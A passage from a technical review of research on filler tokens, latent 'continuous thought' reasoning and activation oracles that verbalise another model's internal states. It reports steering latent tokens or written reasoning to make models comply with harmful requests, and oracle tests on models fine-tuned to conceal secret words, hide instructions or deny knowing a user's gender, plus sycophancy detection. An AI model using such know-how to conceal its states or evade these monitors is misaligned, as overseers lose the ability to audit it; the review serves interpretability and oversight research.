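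The blocked positions can't have computed anything about the multiplication problem, yet the answer improved. The attention formula suggests one way this could happen. If the filler receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention from a later position, that position's output changes from $o$ to

$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the filler's value vectors. Blocked filler has the same value vectors for every problem. It therefore shrinks the ordinary signal and adds a nearly constant vector, which might happen to put the later layers in a better state for answering. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes an explanation of this form and reports that adjusting the activations directly, without any extra tokens, also improves reasoning. The filler may also help as a separator or by moving the answer to a later position, but the strong differences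 between kinds of filler suggest that its generic content matters too.

Other models may still compute in the filler. Brauer and colleagues found that, without filler, the answer position of DeepSeek V3 gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and the filler dots received 13–18%. They also transplanted the keys and values of selected dots between problems that ask for the sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers. Twelve positions where the first number was readable accounted for 93% of the transplant's effect on the answer's rank, while the other 41 had little effect. Information specific to the problem therefore reaches the answer through particular dots.

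The transplants still don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from that information. DeepSeek might do work at the dots that it would otherwise do at the answer position, and gain accuracy for another reason. Blocking the dots' attention to the question would test this, since the gain should disappear if it depends on work done at the dots.

Outsiders can't block attention in a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.5, but they can put the filler before the question, where the filler tokens can't attend to it. Baherwani and colleagues did this by repeating the word "pause". On multiplication, the gain was 8.9 points with filler after the question and 1.6 with filler before it. On nested arithmetic, it was 6.7 points with filler after and −1.6 with filler before. This fits the idea that Opus works on the question at the filler positions. However, filler before the question doesn't separate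 it from the answer, so a model that used filler only as a delimiter would also lose the gain.

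## Latent thoughts fed back into the model

Unlike filler dots, latent thoughts can increase the number of steps a model takes in sequence, so they should help much more than pauses or dots. Researchers disagree about whether trained models use them, and some have drawn opposite conclusions from very similar results.

### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". When a model writes, it turns its last hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for every word, picks one word $x_{t+1}$ and takes that word's embedding $e(x_{t+1})$ as its next input. Between a start marker and an end marker, Coconut skips the choice of a word:

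$$\text{next input}=\begin{cases}e(x_{t+1})&\text{when the model writes}\\h_t&\text{between the markers}\end{cases}$$

Each thought passes through all the layers again. In a 12-layer model, six thoughts lengthen the longest possible chain of computation from 12 layers to 84. But training with six thoughts takes seven forward passes, one after another.

The training curriculum starts with written solutions and replaces one more step with latent thoughts at each stage. For a problem with three written steps and two thoughts per step, the model first learns to write all three steps and the answer. In stage 1, two thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the rest. In stage 2, four thoughts replace the first two steps. In stage 3, six thoughts replace all three, and the model writes only the answer. A loss mask excludes the question and the thoughts, so the thoughts are trained only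 to help the model predict the text that follows, not to reproduce the steps they replaced.

The early stages provide the kind of dense training signal that Pfau and colleagues' models needed before they could use dots. In stage 1, a poor thought can raise the loss on every token of steps 2 and 3, whereas without the curriculum it can raise the loss only on the few tokens of the answer.

### The claim of parallel search

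Hao and colleagues argue that a thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them in parallel, much like a breadth-first search. Their main evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of made-up categories. They trained GPT-2 with Coconut, then moved the end marker so that the model had to write out the remaining steps after zero to six thoughts. With more thoughts, it invented fewer links and gave more correct answers.

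They also measured how likely the model was to name each category next. In one puzzle, after one thought, the model spread its probability over four categories, with the most (0.33) on "lempus". After two thoughts, it put 0.87 on "rorpus", which is connected to one of the other three. If the model had committed to "lempus" after the first thought, it would have continued from there. Across the test set, probability was also more spread out after the first thought than after the second.

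These measurements show that the model was uncertain and later became less so. We would expect the same from an ordinary model that works on a puzzle without searching it in parallel. To show a parallel search, one would have to change the weight of one candidate inside a thought and find that the next thought changes to match. The control models that Hao and colleagues trained are more informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

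| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Questions and answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Thoughts without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum with pauses instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum with no added tokens | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

The last row is the matched control run, which uses no thoughts. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 20.3 points higher than training on questions and answers only, and the control scored 18.8 points higher. These puzzles can therefore be solved without parallel search in the thoughts. Thoughts also gave no benefit on ProntoQA, an easier set of logic puzzles.

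On GSM8k, by contrast, the curriculum alone accounts for 5.1 points of the 17.6-point gain, pauses add 2.5 and real thoughts add another 10.0. This is good evidence that thoughts can do something pauses can't. But the figures come from separate training runs, so part of the gain may be a training effect. Swapping thoughts between problems in the finished GSM8k model would show how much the model still depends on their content.

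### Steering and swapping latent thoughts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Yuyi Zhang and colleagues ran swaps on other models. They used Coconut's curriculum to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B on ProntoQA, with five latent tokens each, and compared them with models that write out their reasoning.

Their steering experiments used a linear probe that detects a property in the hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. They found the smallest change to a hidden state that made the probe stop detecting the property, and applied it to either the latent tokens or the written reasoning. In the first experiment, they tried to make the models comply with 420 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the outcome. Steering the written reasoning succeeded 50.0% of the time with Llama 3 and 57.9% with Llama 2, while steering the latent tokens succeeded 5.0% and 0% of the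 time. With Qwen the difference was small, at 11.9% against 9.6%. In the second experiment, they steered Qwen towards a cheerful personality. Its success rate rose from 8% to 94% when they steered the written reasoning, but only from 7.5% to 9.5% when they steered the latent tokens.

For the swaps, they gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

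| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before → after | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Swapping the latent tokens changed some answers but hardly affected accuracy. Yuyi Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning. That seems right for these models on these questions.

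The result is harder to generalise because the models had learned to produce latent tokens on ProntoQA, where GPT-2 needed none, and then faced completely different kinds of questions. Harmfulness and cheerfulness also aren't steps in a logic puzzle. The comparison with written reasoning exaggerates the contrast too, because written reasoning often states its conclusion, and a model given another question's reasoning may copy the wrong answer. Yuyi Zhang and colleagues reproduced Coconut's GSM8k result with GPT-2, at 34.2%, but ran their swap experiments only on the four larger models.

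#### The shortcut experiments

They also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data that contained shortcuts. In one version of MMLU, the correct answer was option C in about 75% of the training questions. On a balanced test, accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data.

One model was trained on HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, with an added passage that was related to the right answer but didn't state it. It scored almost 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

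They attribute this to the latent tokens, partly because errors caused by the passage rose from 20% after the first epoch, when all reasoning was still written, to nearly 100% from the second, when latent tokens were introduced. But the second epoch was also a second pass over the biased data. The experiments compare biased and unbiased training data, using Coconut in both cases. A model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout might have learned the same shortcut. The experiments therefore show that Coconut doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, but not that it encourages them.

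*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also infers from a noise test that latent reasoning models use shortcuts. Strong noise on the last token of written reasoning cut accuracy to nearly zero, while almost all the latent methods kept some accuracy when noise disrupted their latent tokens. This is weak evidence of shortcuts, because GPT-2 solved 16.5% of GSM8k problems after training only on questions and answers. A model could therefore depend heavily on its latent tokens and still score well above zero without them.

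### Latent thoughts in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Ishan Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, tested latent thoughts before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B with LoRA on 12,002 chess positions, each paired with a strong move and a five-section explanation covering king safety, checks, captures, threats and improvements. After ordinary fine-tuning, 38% of the model's moves were legal.

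The curriculum then replaced one section at a time with two latent thoughts. The share of legal moves rose to 46% in the first stage and 48% in the second, but fell to 19% in the third. This was below the preset minimum of 20%, so Kshirsagar stopped the curriculum and continued with the stage-2 model. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal moves and gave more reward for better ones, raised this share to 61% on 100 test positions. The moves got no stronger, matching the chess engine's first choice 9 or 10% of the time at every stage, about as often as random legal moves would.

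Kshirsagar then compared the normal model with five interventions on its four thoughts. The fixed vector was the average of thoughts from 30 other positions, and the noise vectors had the same length as that average but random directions. Padding replaced each thought with the embedding of an unused filler token to keep the sequence at its original length. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal.

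| Thoughts | Before RL, 100 positions | After RL, 100 positions | After RL, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| Fixed vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Noise | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The 58% for the normal model comes from a rerun of the model that had scored 61%. The larger test covered only the model after reinforcement learning, and its 1,000 positions include the original 100. It confirmed that removing the thoughts lowers the score slightly, by 2.0 points ($p=0.02$). The fixed vector and the noise still made no measurable difference. From the published counts of changed results, the 95% interval for the drop in score runs from about −0.7 to 1.1 points with the fixed vector, and from −0.2 to 2.6 with noise. This suggests that the content of the thoughts helps little, if at all.

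The collapse with zeros is weak evidence about the model's chess ability, because the zeros seem to have disrupted its ability to write an answer at all. In the larger test, only 19.0% of the outputs with zeros were in the required format, and 11.3% contained a legal move. About 59% of the usable outputs were therefore legal, close to the normal 56.7%. With padding, the figure was 55%. However, the usable outputs with zeros may have come from easier positions.

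The thoughts also contained little that could have helped. The average cosine similarity between thoughts at different positions was 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. A tool that correctly predicted the next piece of written explanations from their hidden states about 94% of the time found nothing coherent in the thoughts. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Coconut, where thoughts from different examples became almost identical after two steps.

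In this chess model, reinforcement learning couldn't have repaired the collapse directly, because its gradient reached only the written output. Kshirsagar tried a variant that sampled a word at each thought position so that the gradient could also reach the thoughts. It ended at 50% legal moves, compared with 61% for the original method. However, sampling had already lowered the starting point to 44%, and the variant's gradient estimates are biased, so the result doesn't rule out that better thoughts would have helped.

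Kshirsagar interprets the results to mean that latent training improved the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use its latent thoughts when it plays. The interventions support the second claim. Testing the first would require a run on the same schedule with the sections deleted and no thoughts inserted, like the control in which GPT-2 solved ProsQA without latent thoughts. Without such a run, the rise from 38% to 48% could be due to further training or to shorter explanations. There was also little for the thoughts to contribute, since they replaced only the sections on king safety and checks, and the model still wrote the other three before choosing a move. All the results come from one base model, with one training run per checkpoint.

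### Experiments that find causal use

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives the clearest opposing evidence. Its task requires the model to combine an intermediate result with a final input. The experiment takes two problems, A and B, with the same final input but different intermediate results, copies the hidden state at one latent position from B into A, and tests whether the model now gives B's answer.

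| Position of the copied state | Answer no longer A's | Answer becomes B's |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| Thought 5 | – | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | – | 0% |

General damage would make the model wrong, but wouldn't make it give B's answer in particular. The first thoughts therefore carry a result that the model uses. The start marker had the largest effect, so the model had already worked out much of the result before the first thought. The effect had almost disappeared by the fifth thought, so a test of the last thoughts alone would have suggested that the model ignores them all.

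*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the early thoughts matter most. Removing them sharply reduced performance, and thoughts transplanted from another problem steered the answer more reliably than written reasoning did.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds controls that most of this work lacks. The methods it tests include CODI, which trains a model with latent thoughts to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in writing (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). An earlier study found that CODI's thoughts alternate between storing and computing results. According to Kshirsagar's summary, control models without CODI's feedback or curriculum showed the same pattern, so the pattern can't be evidence that the feedback does anything.

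When the experimenters removed the thoughts at test time, most of the models got much worse at arithmetic, but one Coconut variant improved. They concluded that the need for thoughts depends on the task. They also corrupted the input and restored the normal states at selected positions. Across models and tasks, restoring the states at the question positions recovered more performance than restoring those at the thought positions.

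Kshirsagar also discusses Switch, a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to use latent thoughts in mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved with latent thoughts, replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them lowered it by 19.0 points, and replacing them with noise lowered it by 9.5. The order is roughly the same as in chess, but Switch's developers take it as evidence that the thoughts contribute to the model's answers. Because they kept only problems the model had solved, these changes could lower the score but not raise it. All three figures would also fit a sample of only 21 problems, in which noise would have made two answers wrong.

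### Training thoughts to carry content

If thoughts collapse because nothing in the loss requires them to differ, one remedy is to give each thought a target of its own. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, do this for models that reason about images. During training, a small decoder $D$ receives thought $h_k$ and has to write the next step of a known solution:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forward}}=-\frac1K\sum_{k}\ln P_D(\text{step }k+1\mid h_k).$$

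The gradient flows through the decoder into the thought, so the model learns to put the step's content in the thought. Another loss measures how well each thought predicts the next one. A third aligns the decoder's hidden states with the thoughts. As written, this third loss blocks the gradient at the thoughts, so it trains only the decoder and affects the thoughts indirectly at most. The decoder isn't needed after training.

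This makes it likely that the thoughts contain reasoning but, as with any probe, doesn't show that the answer depends on them. Supervision also doesn't always raise accuracy. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) retrained several methods on the same data, including SIM-CoT, which also supervises each step through a decoder. On GSM8k with GPT-2, SIM-CoT scored 33.1% and Coconut 34.1%. With Llama 3.2 1B, SIM-CoT scored 39.0% and Coconut 33.2%. Most of these scores come from single runs.

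Ramji and colleagues restrict attention during part of the training. Their abstract vocabulary tokens can attend to a written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the abstract tokens, so anything the answer gains from the written solution must pass through the abstract tokens. This restriction doesn't push the model to use the abstract tokens on questions it can answer directly, because the question itself remains visible.

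Zhou and colleagues' own method keeps the most important 20% of tokens in each step of a written solution as text and replaces each stretch between them with one latent thought. A separate model scores the tokens' importance. With Qwen3-1.7B, keeping the most important tokens gave an average of 65.4% over four mathematics tests, compared with 64.1% for random tokens, 62.1% for the least important ones and 62.0% for Coconut. This ranking suggests that the gain comes from the text the model writes, but the comparison doesn't test whether the latent thoughts have any effect.

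They also added noise to the Llama model's hidden states while it reasoned about GSM8k problems. Coconut lost more accuracy than their method, which they present as an advantage of their method. In the noise test described earlier, the same kind of robustness was interpreted as a symptom of shortcuts. Both interpretations are possible, since a model can stay accurate despite the noise either because it ignores its latent thoughts or because its written tokens preserve the important numbers.

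*Latent Thoughts Tuning* compares its trained thoughts with pauses. Using pauses throughout lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 11.3%. But poorly trained thoughts can do worse than pauses. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with pauses and 45.3% with thoughts trained without the third stage.

### Latent thoughts about images

In vision-language models, latent tokens are meant to work like mental pictures, but most evidence so far suggests that they don't. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* covers four such models (LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR). In one test, it replaced their latent tokens with ones made from random parts of the image, which look normal to the model. The paper suggests that the models might benefit from better latent tokens than the ones they generate. If so, the weakness would be in producing the tokens, not in reading them.

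*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* reports that Monet's answers barely changed when the same vector replaced every latent token across all questions. Performance fell sharply only when near-zero values replaced the tokens in one variant of the model. As in the chess study, these values interfered with writing, and the output became repetitive.

### Task, curriculum or test

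The choice of task explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, with the same base model and method, latent thoughts scored 10.0 points higher than pauses on GSM8k but only 0.4 points higher on ProsQA. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also found that the effect of removing thoughts varied by task. The strongest negative results come from models that didn't much need their latent thoughts. Yuyi Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on ProntoQA, and the chess model could still write out most of its analysis.

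Whether the model learns useful latent thoughts depends on the curriculum. Without it, GPT-2 with latent thoughts scored slightly lower on GSM8k than GPT-2 trained only on questions and answers. If the curriculum stops early, most of the reasoning stays in words, so the model needs the latent thoughts for less of it.

Differences between tests explain some of the conflicting conclusions, especially when tests zero or remove the thoughts, which can hurt a model whether or not it reads them. But tests that swap thoughts also disagree. In one study, putting another problem's content into the first thought produced that problem's answer 80% of the time, while in another, swapping all five latent tokens changed at most 23% of answers. The studies also differ in model size and task, and nobody has separated the two effects by training one model with the same curriculum on both kinds of task and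 applying the same swaps to each. *CALR* (2026) describes a suitable set of tests for mathematics problems. It uses swapped and fixed thoughts to measure the effect of content, and random vectors and removal to measure sensitivity to disruption.

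## Models trained to describe another model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer ordinary-language questions about the internal states of another model, called the target. Its added input tokens are activation vectors taken from the target. A user might ask which word the target has learned to conceal, or why it is about to abandon a line of reasoning. If the oracle ignores the vectors, it can still give fluent and often correct answers, which the user may mistake for a report on the target's internal state.

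### How an oracle receives the vectors

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on an earlier method called LatentQA. The target first processes a text, and the experimenter records its hidden states at one or more positions in a chosen layer. The oracle is usually a copy of the target with LoRA adapters. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each recorded vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, each recorded vector $v_i$ is added to the hidden state $h_i$ at its placeholder:

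$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ and gives it the same length as $h_i$, so vectors from different layers are added at the same scale. The oracle loses any information in their original lengths. LatentQA replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the second layer, the states at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

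They fine-tuned each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Give the tokens just before or after the recorded positions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a statement is true |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Describe the instructions in the target's system prompt |

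The training vectors all came from the original target. The main tests used fine-tuned versions of it, which the oracle had never seen.

### The results of December 2025

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses internal states. On models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, the oracle identified the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

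In a third test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a secret instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. According to Anthropic, an AI company whose staff took part in the research, prompting Llama worked better than the oracle on this task. The result is also harder to interpret than those of the first two tests because the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form, so an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it.

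The fourth test gave the oracle the difference between an original model's vectors and a fine-tuned model's vectors on the same prompt. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to identify what the fine-tuning was about. The agent scored 2 out of 5, about the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 meant that it identified the topic (such as risky financial advice) but not that the advice was harmful. Most of these fine-tuned models behaved normally outside their topic, so a higher score may not have been possible.

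### Two ways to answer without describing the target's state

An oracle can ignore its added tokens and answer from the question and its own knowledge. For example, if someone asks whether the target model believes that the Earth is flat, the oracle can say no without using any activation vectors.

The oracle can also recover the nearby text from the vectors and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Suppose the target has read "The Eiffel Tower stands in" and the user asks which city it will name. The oracle can reconstruct the sentence and complete it with "Paris" by itself. It has used the vectors, but the user learns nothing from its answer that they couldn't learn from the text. Context prediction, which makes up 60% of the training data, directly rewards recovering the text.

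Removing or swapping the vectors shows whether an oracle ignores them, but not whether it relies on text inversion. An oracle that does would reconstruct the other text from the swapped vectors and change its answer, so the content effect would be large.

If every example uses the same target, the vectors are a function of the text. Like latent thoughts, they can save computation but add no information. The vectors can carry information that the text lacks if the target's weights differ between examples, as with 20 models that conceal different words. Tests on such models are therefore much better evidence that an oracle describes the target.

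Even then, the oracle might infer something that the target hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a target that has detected several things about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics could combine these clues itself and wrongly report that the target believes the user is Irish.

### Baselines that see only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies verbalisers, the wider family of models that put activations into words. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The first version of the paper appeared in 2025, before the oracles, and tested two earlier methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a verbaliser on LatentQA data, while Patchscopes inserts a vector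 into a model that has not been trained for this.

The benchmark asked six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. Earlier work had used it to evaluate verbalisers. The baseline was the same model given the text and the question but no vectors. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
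| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The vectors gave no overall advantage over the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer-15 vectors and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. This Llama's average accuracy was again 64%. The result shows that a verbaliser could reach LIT's score by reconstructing the text, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

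A text-only baseline can fail just because the question is badly worded, which would make the vectors look more informative than they are. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) guards against this by asking the model about the text in 32 wordings. One of the paper's tasks is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

### Original and shuffled facts

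Li and colleagues tested whether verbalisers can report facts that only the target has learned. They wrote biographies of invented people with six attributes each, including country of origin and favourite food, and fine-tuned a target on them. They then recorded the target's vectors on text about these people that didn't state the answers. In the original dataset, the attributes fit the names. A second version shuffled the attributes between people, and a third used made-up names and attributes.

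Shuffling keeps the names and the possible answers, and breaks only the link between them. Suppose the original dataset gives Ahmed Hassan's country as Egypt and the shuffled one gives Italy. A verbaliser that recovers the name and guesses the country from it will output Egypt, which is right only for the original dataset. One that reports what the target learned should be right for both.

The table compares LIT with a Llama that received only the text and the question. The averages cover all six attributes.

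| Facts | Country, text only | Country, LIT | Average, text only | Average, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results on shuffled facts show that LIT mostly didn't use what the target had learned, even though it beat the text-only model on the original facts. Li and colleagues attribute part of that lead to training that taught LIT to answer briefly, since they counted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. When the verbaliser was given vectors from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones.

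In the reverse case, the verbaliser had learned the made-up facts and the target hadn't. LIT averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing from the list would explain part of both scores.

A verbaliser can score low on shuffled facts even if it reads its vectors correctly, because the vectors may not contain the fact. A target that reads a name won't necessarily retrieve the person's favourite food. Karvonen and colleagues found that their targets answered over 80% of open questions about shuffled facts correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance.

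They mainly reply to the criticism that oracles did better on this test than earlier verbalisers. The text contained only "My name is" and a name, yet the oracles for open-weight models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so these scores are probably well above guessing. The scores are evidence that the oracles extract some privileged information, though the open-weight oracles were usually wrong.

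### Tasks on which the oracles failed

In 2026, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models. On three tasks where text inversion couldn't help, they performed at or near chance:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.
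- **Sycophancy.** The target had changed its answer to suit the user, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
- **Missing information.** A logic puzzle lacked a fact needed to solve it, and the oracle couldn't identify what the target was confused about.

The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a target was about to backtrack on its reasoning. However, when the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the position where the activations were recorded. The answers were also often too vague to disprove, and when pressed for more, the oracles confidently gave made-up details.

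A tester can check whether an oracle answers from its own knowledge by asking the same question without the vectors, a test called a no-activation baseline. This matters for topics that Chinese models avoid discussing, because the Qwen oracle learned about them from the same pretraining data as its target. The oracle sometimes gave more information about these topics without the vectors than with them, so its correct answers don't show that the target was concealing the same facts. The study recommends both this baseline and controls for text inversion as standard checks.

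The oracles had some success on tasks closer to their training. They detected small artificial changes to the target's activations before these affected its text, chose among plausible reasons for backtracking, and predicted neighbouring tokens. The first result is the strongest evidence that they use more than the text, since the text hadn't yet changed.

### The developers' reply

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept that current oracles are vague and often hallucinate, but argue that some tests underestimate them. Karvonen, who led the original work, mentored the project.

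On a sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as chance, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it still tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was the right answer. Bauer and colleagues measured an AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.50. The vectors therefore did affect the oracle in a useful way. We can't tell from the AUC whether the oracle detected the user's influence or found signs of it in the reasoning it reconstructed.

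The oracle was better at explaining why the target was backtracking when it received more vectors. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last position and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which received the full text instead of vectors, at about 20 positions and did better at 50. But Qwen3-8B had no fine-tuning on questions of this kind, so the oracle's lead could come from its training.

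A fairer comparison is to train a second model on the same questions, giving it the text instead of the vectors. If the target is always the same, this model could do as well as an oracle, because it is a copy of the target and could recompute the activations itself. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in the project and got similar performance from both, but they don't trust the run enough to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, they say, oracles would still be useful for locating information in particular activations and for auditing modified models, but they would not be a better way to monitor a model whose text is available.

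### Better data, more layers and stronger injection

Bauer and colleagues also changed how they trained their oracles. They found that answering the questions in the original conversational data often required details that the vectors probably didn't contain, which encourages guessing. To produce the replacement data, another language model splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes text inversion less rewarding, although it depends on that model's estimate of what the activations contain.

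AObench is a set of 11 tests built to measure progress, including tests for secret words, sycophancy, missing information and backtracking. Scores are adjusted for chance. Replacing only the conversational data raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, while changing only the context prediction text, from web text to the target's own writing, raised it to 0.274. Recording vectors from about 62% of the way through the target, instead of halfway, added 0.025, and using five neighbouring layers helped more. All the changes together brought the score to 0.435.

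The last change doubled the strength of the injection. If $h_i$ and $v_i$ are at right angles, the injected vector contributes half of the squared length of the result under the original formula, and doubling it raises that share to four fifths. The overall score rose only slightly, but the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give their tokens roughly equal weight, so a single token that carries most of the information needs extra emphasis. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205 across all the changes, which means many answers were still vague.

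One AObench test gives the oracle vectors recorded at identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answer changes. If the answer changes, the oracle isn't relying on those tokens alone. It could still be doing text inversion, because attention may have carried words from the earlier context into the recorded vectors.

The loss was a poor guide to these improvements. Bauer and colleagues report that the context-prediction loss falls very predictably with more training, but they warn that the oracle may just be learning surface statistics of the text. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward that depended partly on whether swapping the vectors changed the answer, and some test scores rose while others fell.

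A simpler remedy, which needs no training, is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

### Reconstructing the text openly

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing the question, and a separate model answers the question from that reconstruction. The user can read the reconstruction to see whether an error was already in it or was introduced by the answering model.

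The reconstruction model was first trained to reproduce the source text. It was then trained to prefer, among several reconstructions of each text, those that preserved the text's meaning, details, names and numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the overall score on questions about the source text rose from 46% to 61%. An activation oracle scored 42% and the best earlier method 49%. Across decoders, the largest gains over the best earlier method were 17.1 points for the gist of a text and 9.3 for its details.

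Qwen3-32B judged the reconstructions both during training and in the final test, so part of the gain may reflect its scoring biases. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the short word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%. The method fabricated fewer patient names on clinical summaries, where a different model did the scoring. But all these tests measure how well the method recovers the source text, so they don't show whether it can reveal information that the target model left out of its text.

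### The same text with different hidden words

A natural language autoencoder is a verbaliser that describes a vector $h$ in a short paragraph and is trained without questions. A second model uses the paragraph to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the vector. Training reduces the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, so the paragraph has to depend on $h$.

A paragraph can depend on a vector closely enough to identify it and still not describe it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which the paragraphs picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than the paragraphs at classifying what the vectors represented.

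Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran one of the clearest controls for text inversion. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", then gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models. At positions where the text was identical, the verbalisers' paragraphs named the copy's own word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

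Text inversion and the verbaliser's prior knowledge would each give the same answer for all three copies, so the difference must come from the vectors. But this is a favourable case, because fine-tuning on one secret word can leave a trace of it throughout the model's activations. A brief state that arises while the model solves one problem may be much harder to detect.

### When an oracle learns to leave out a word

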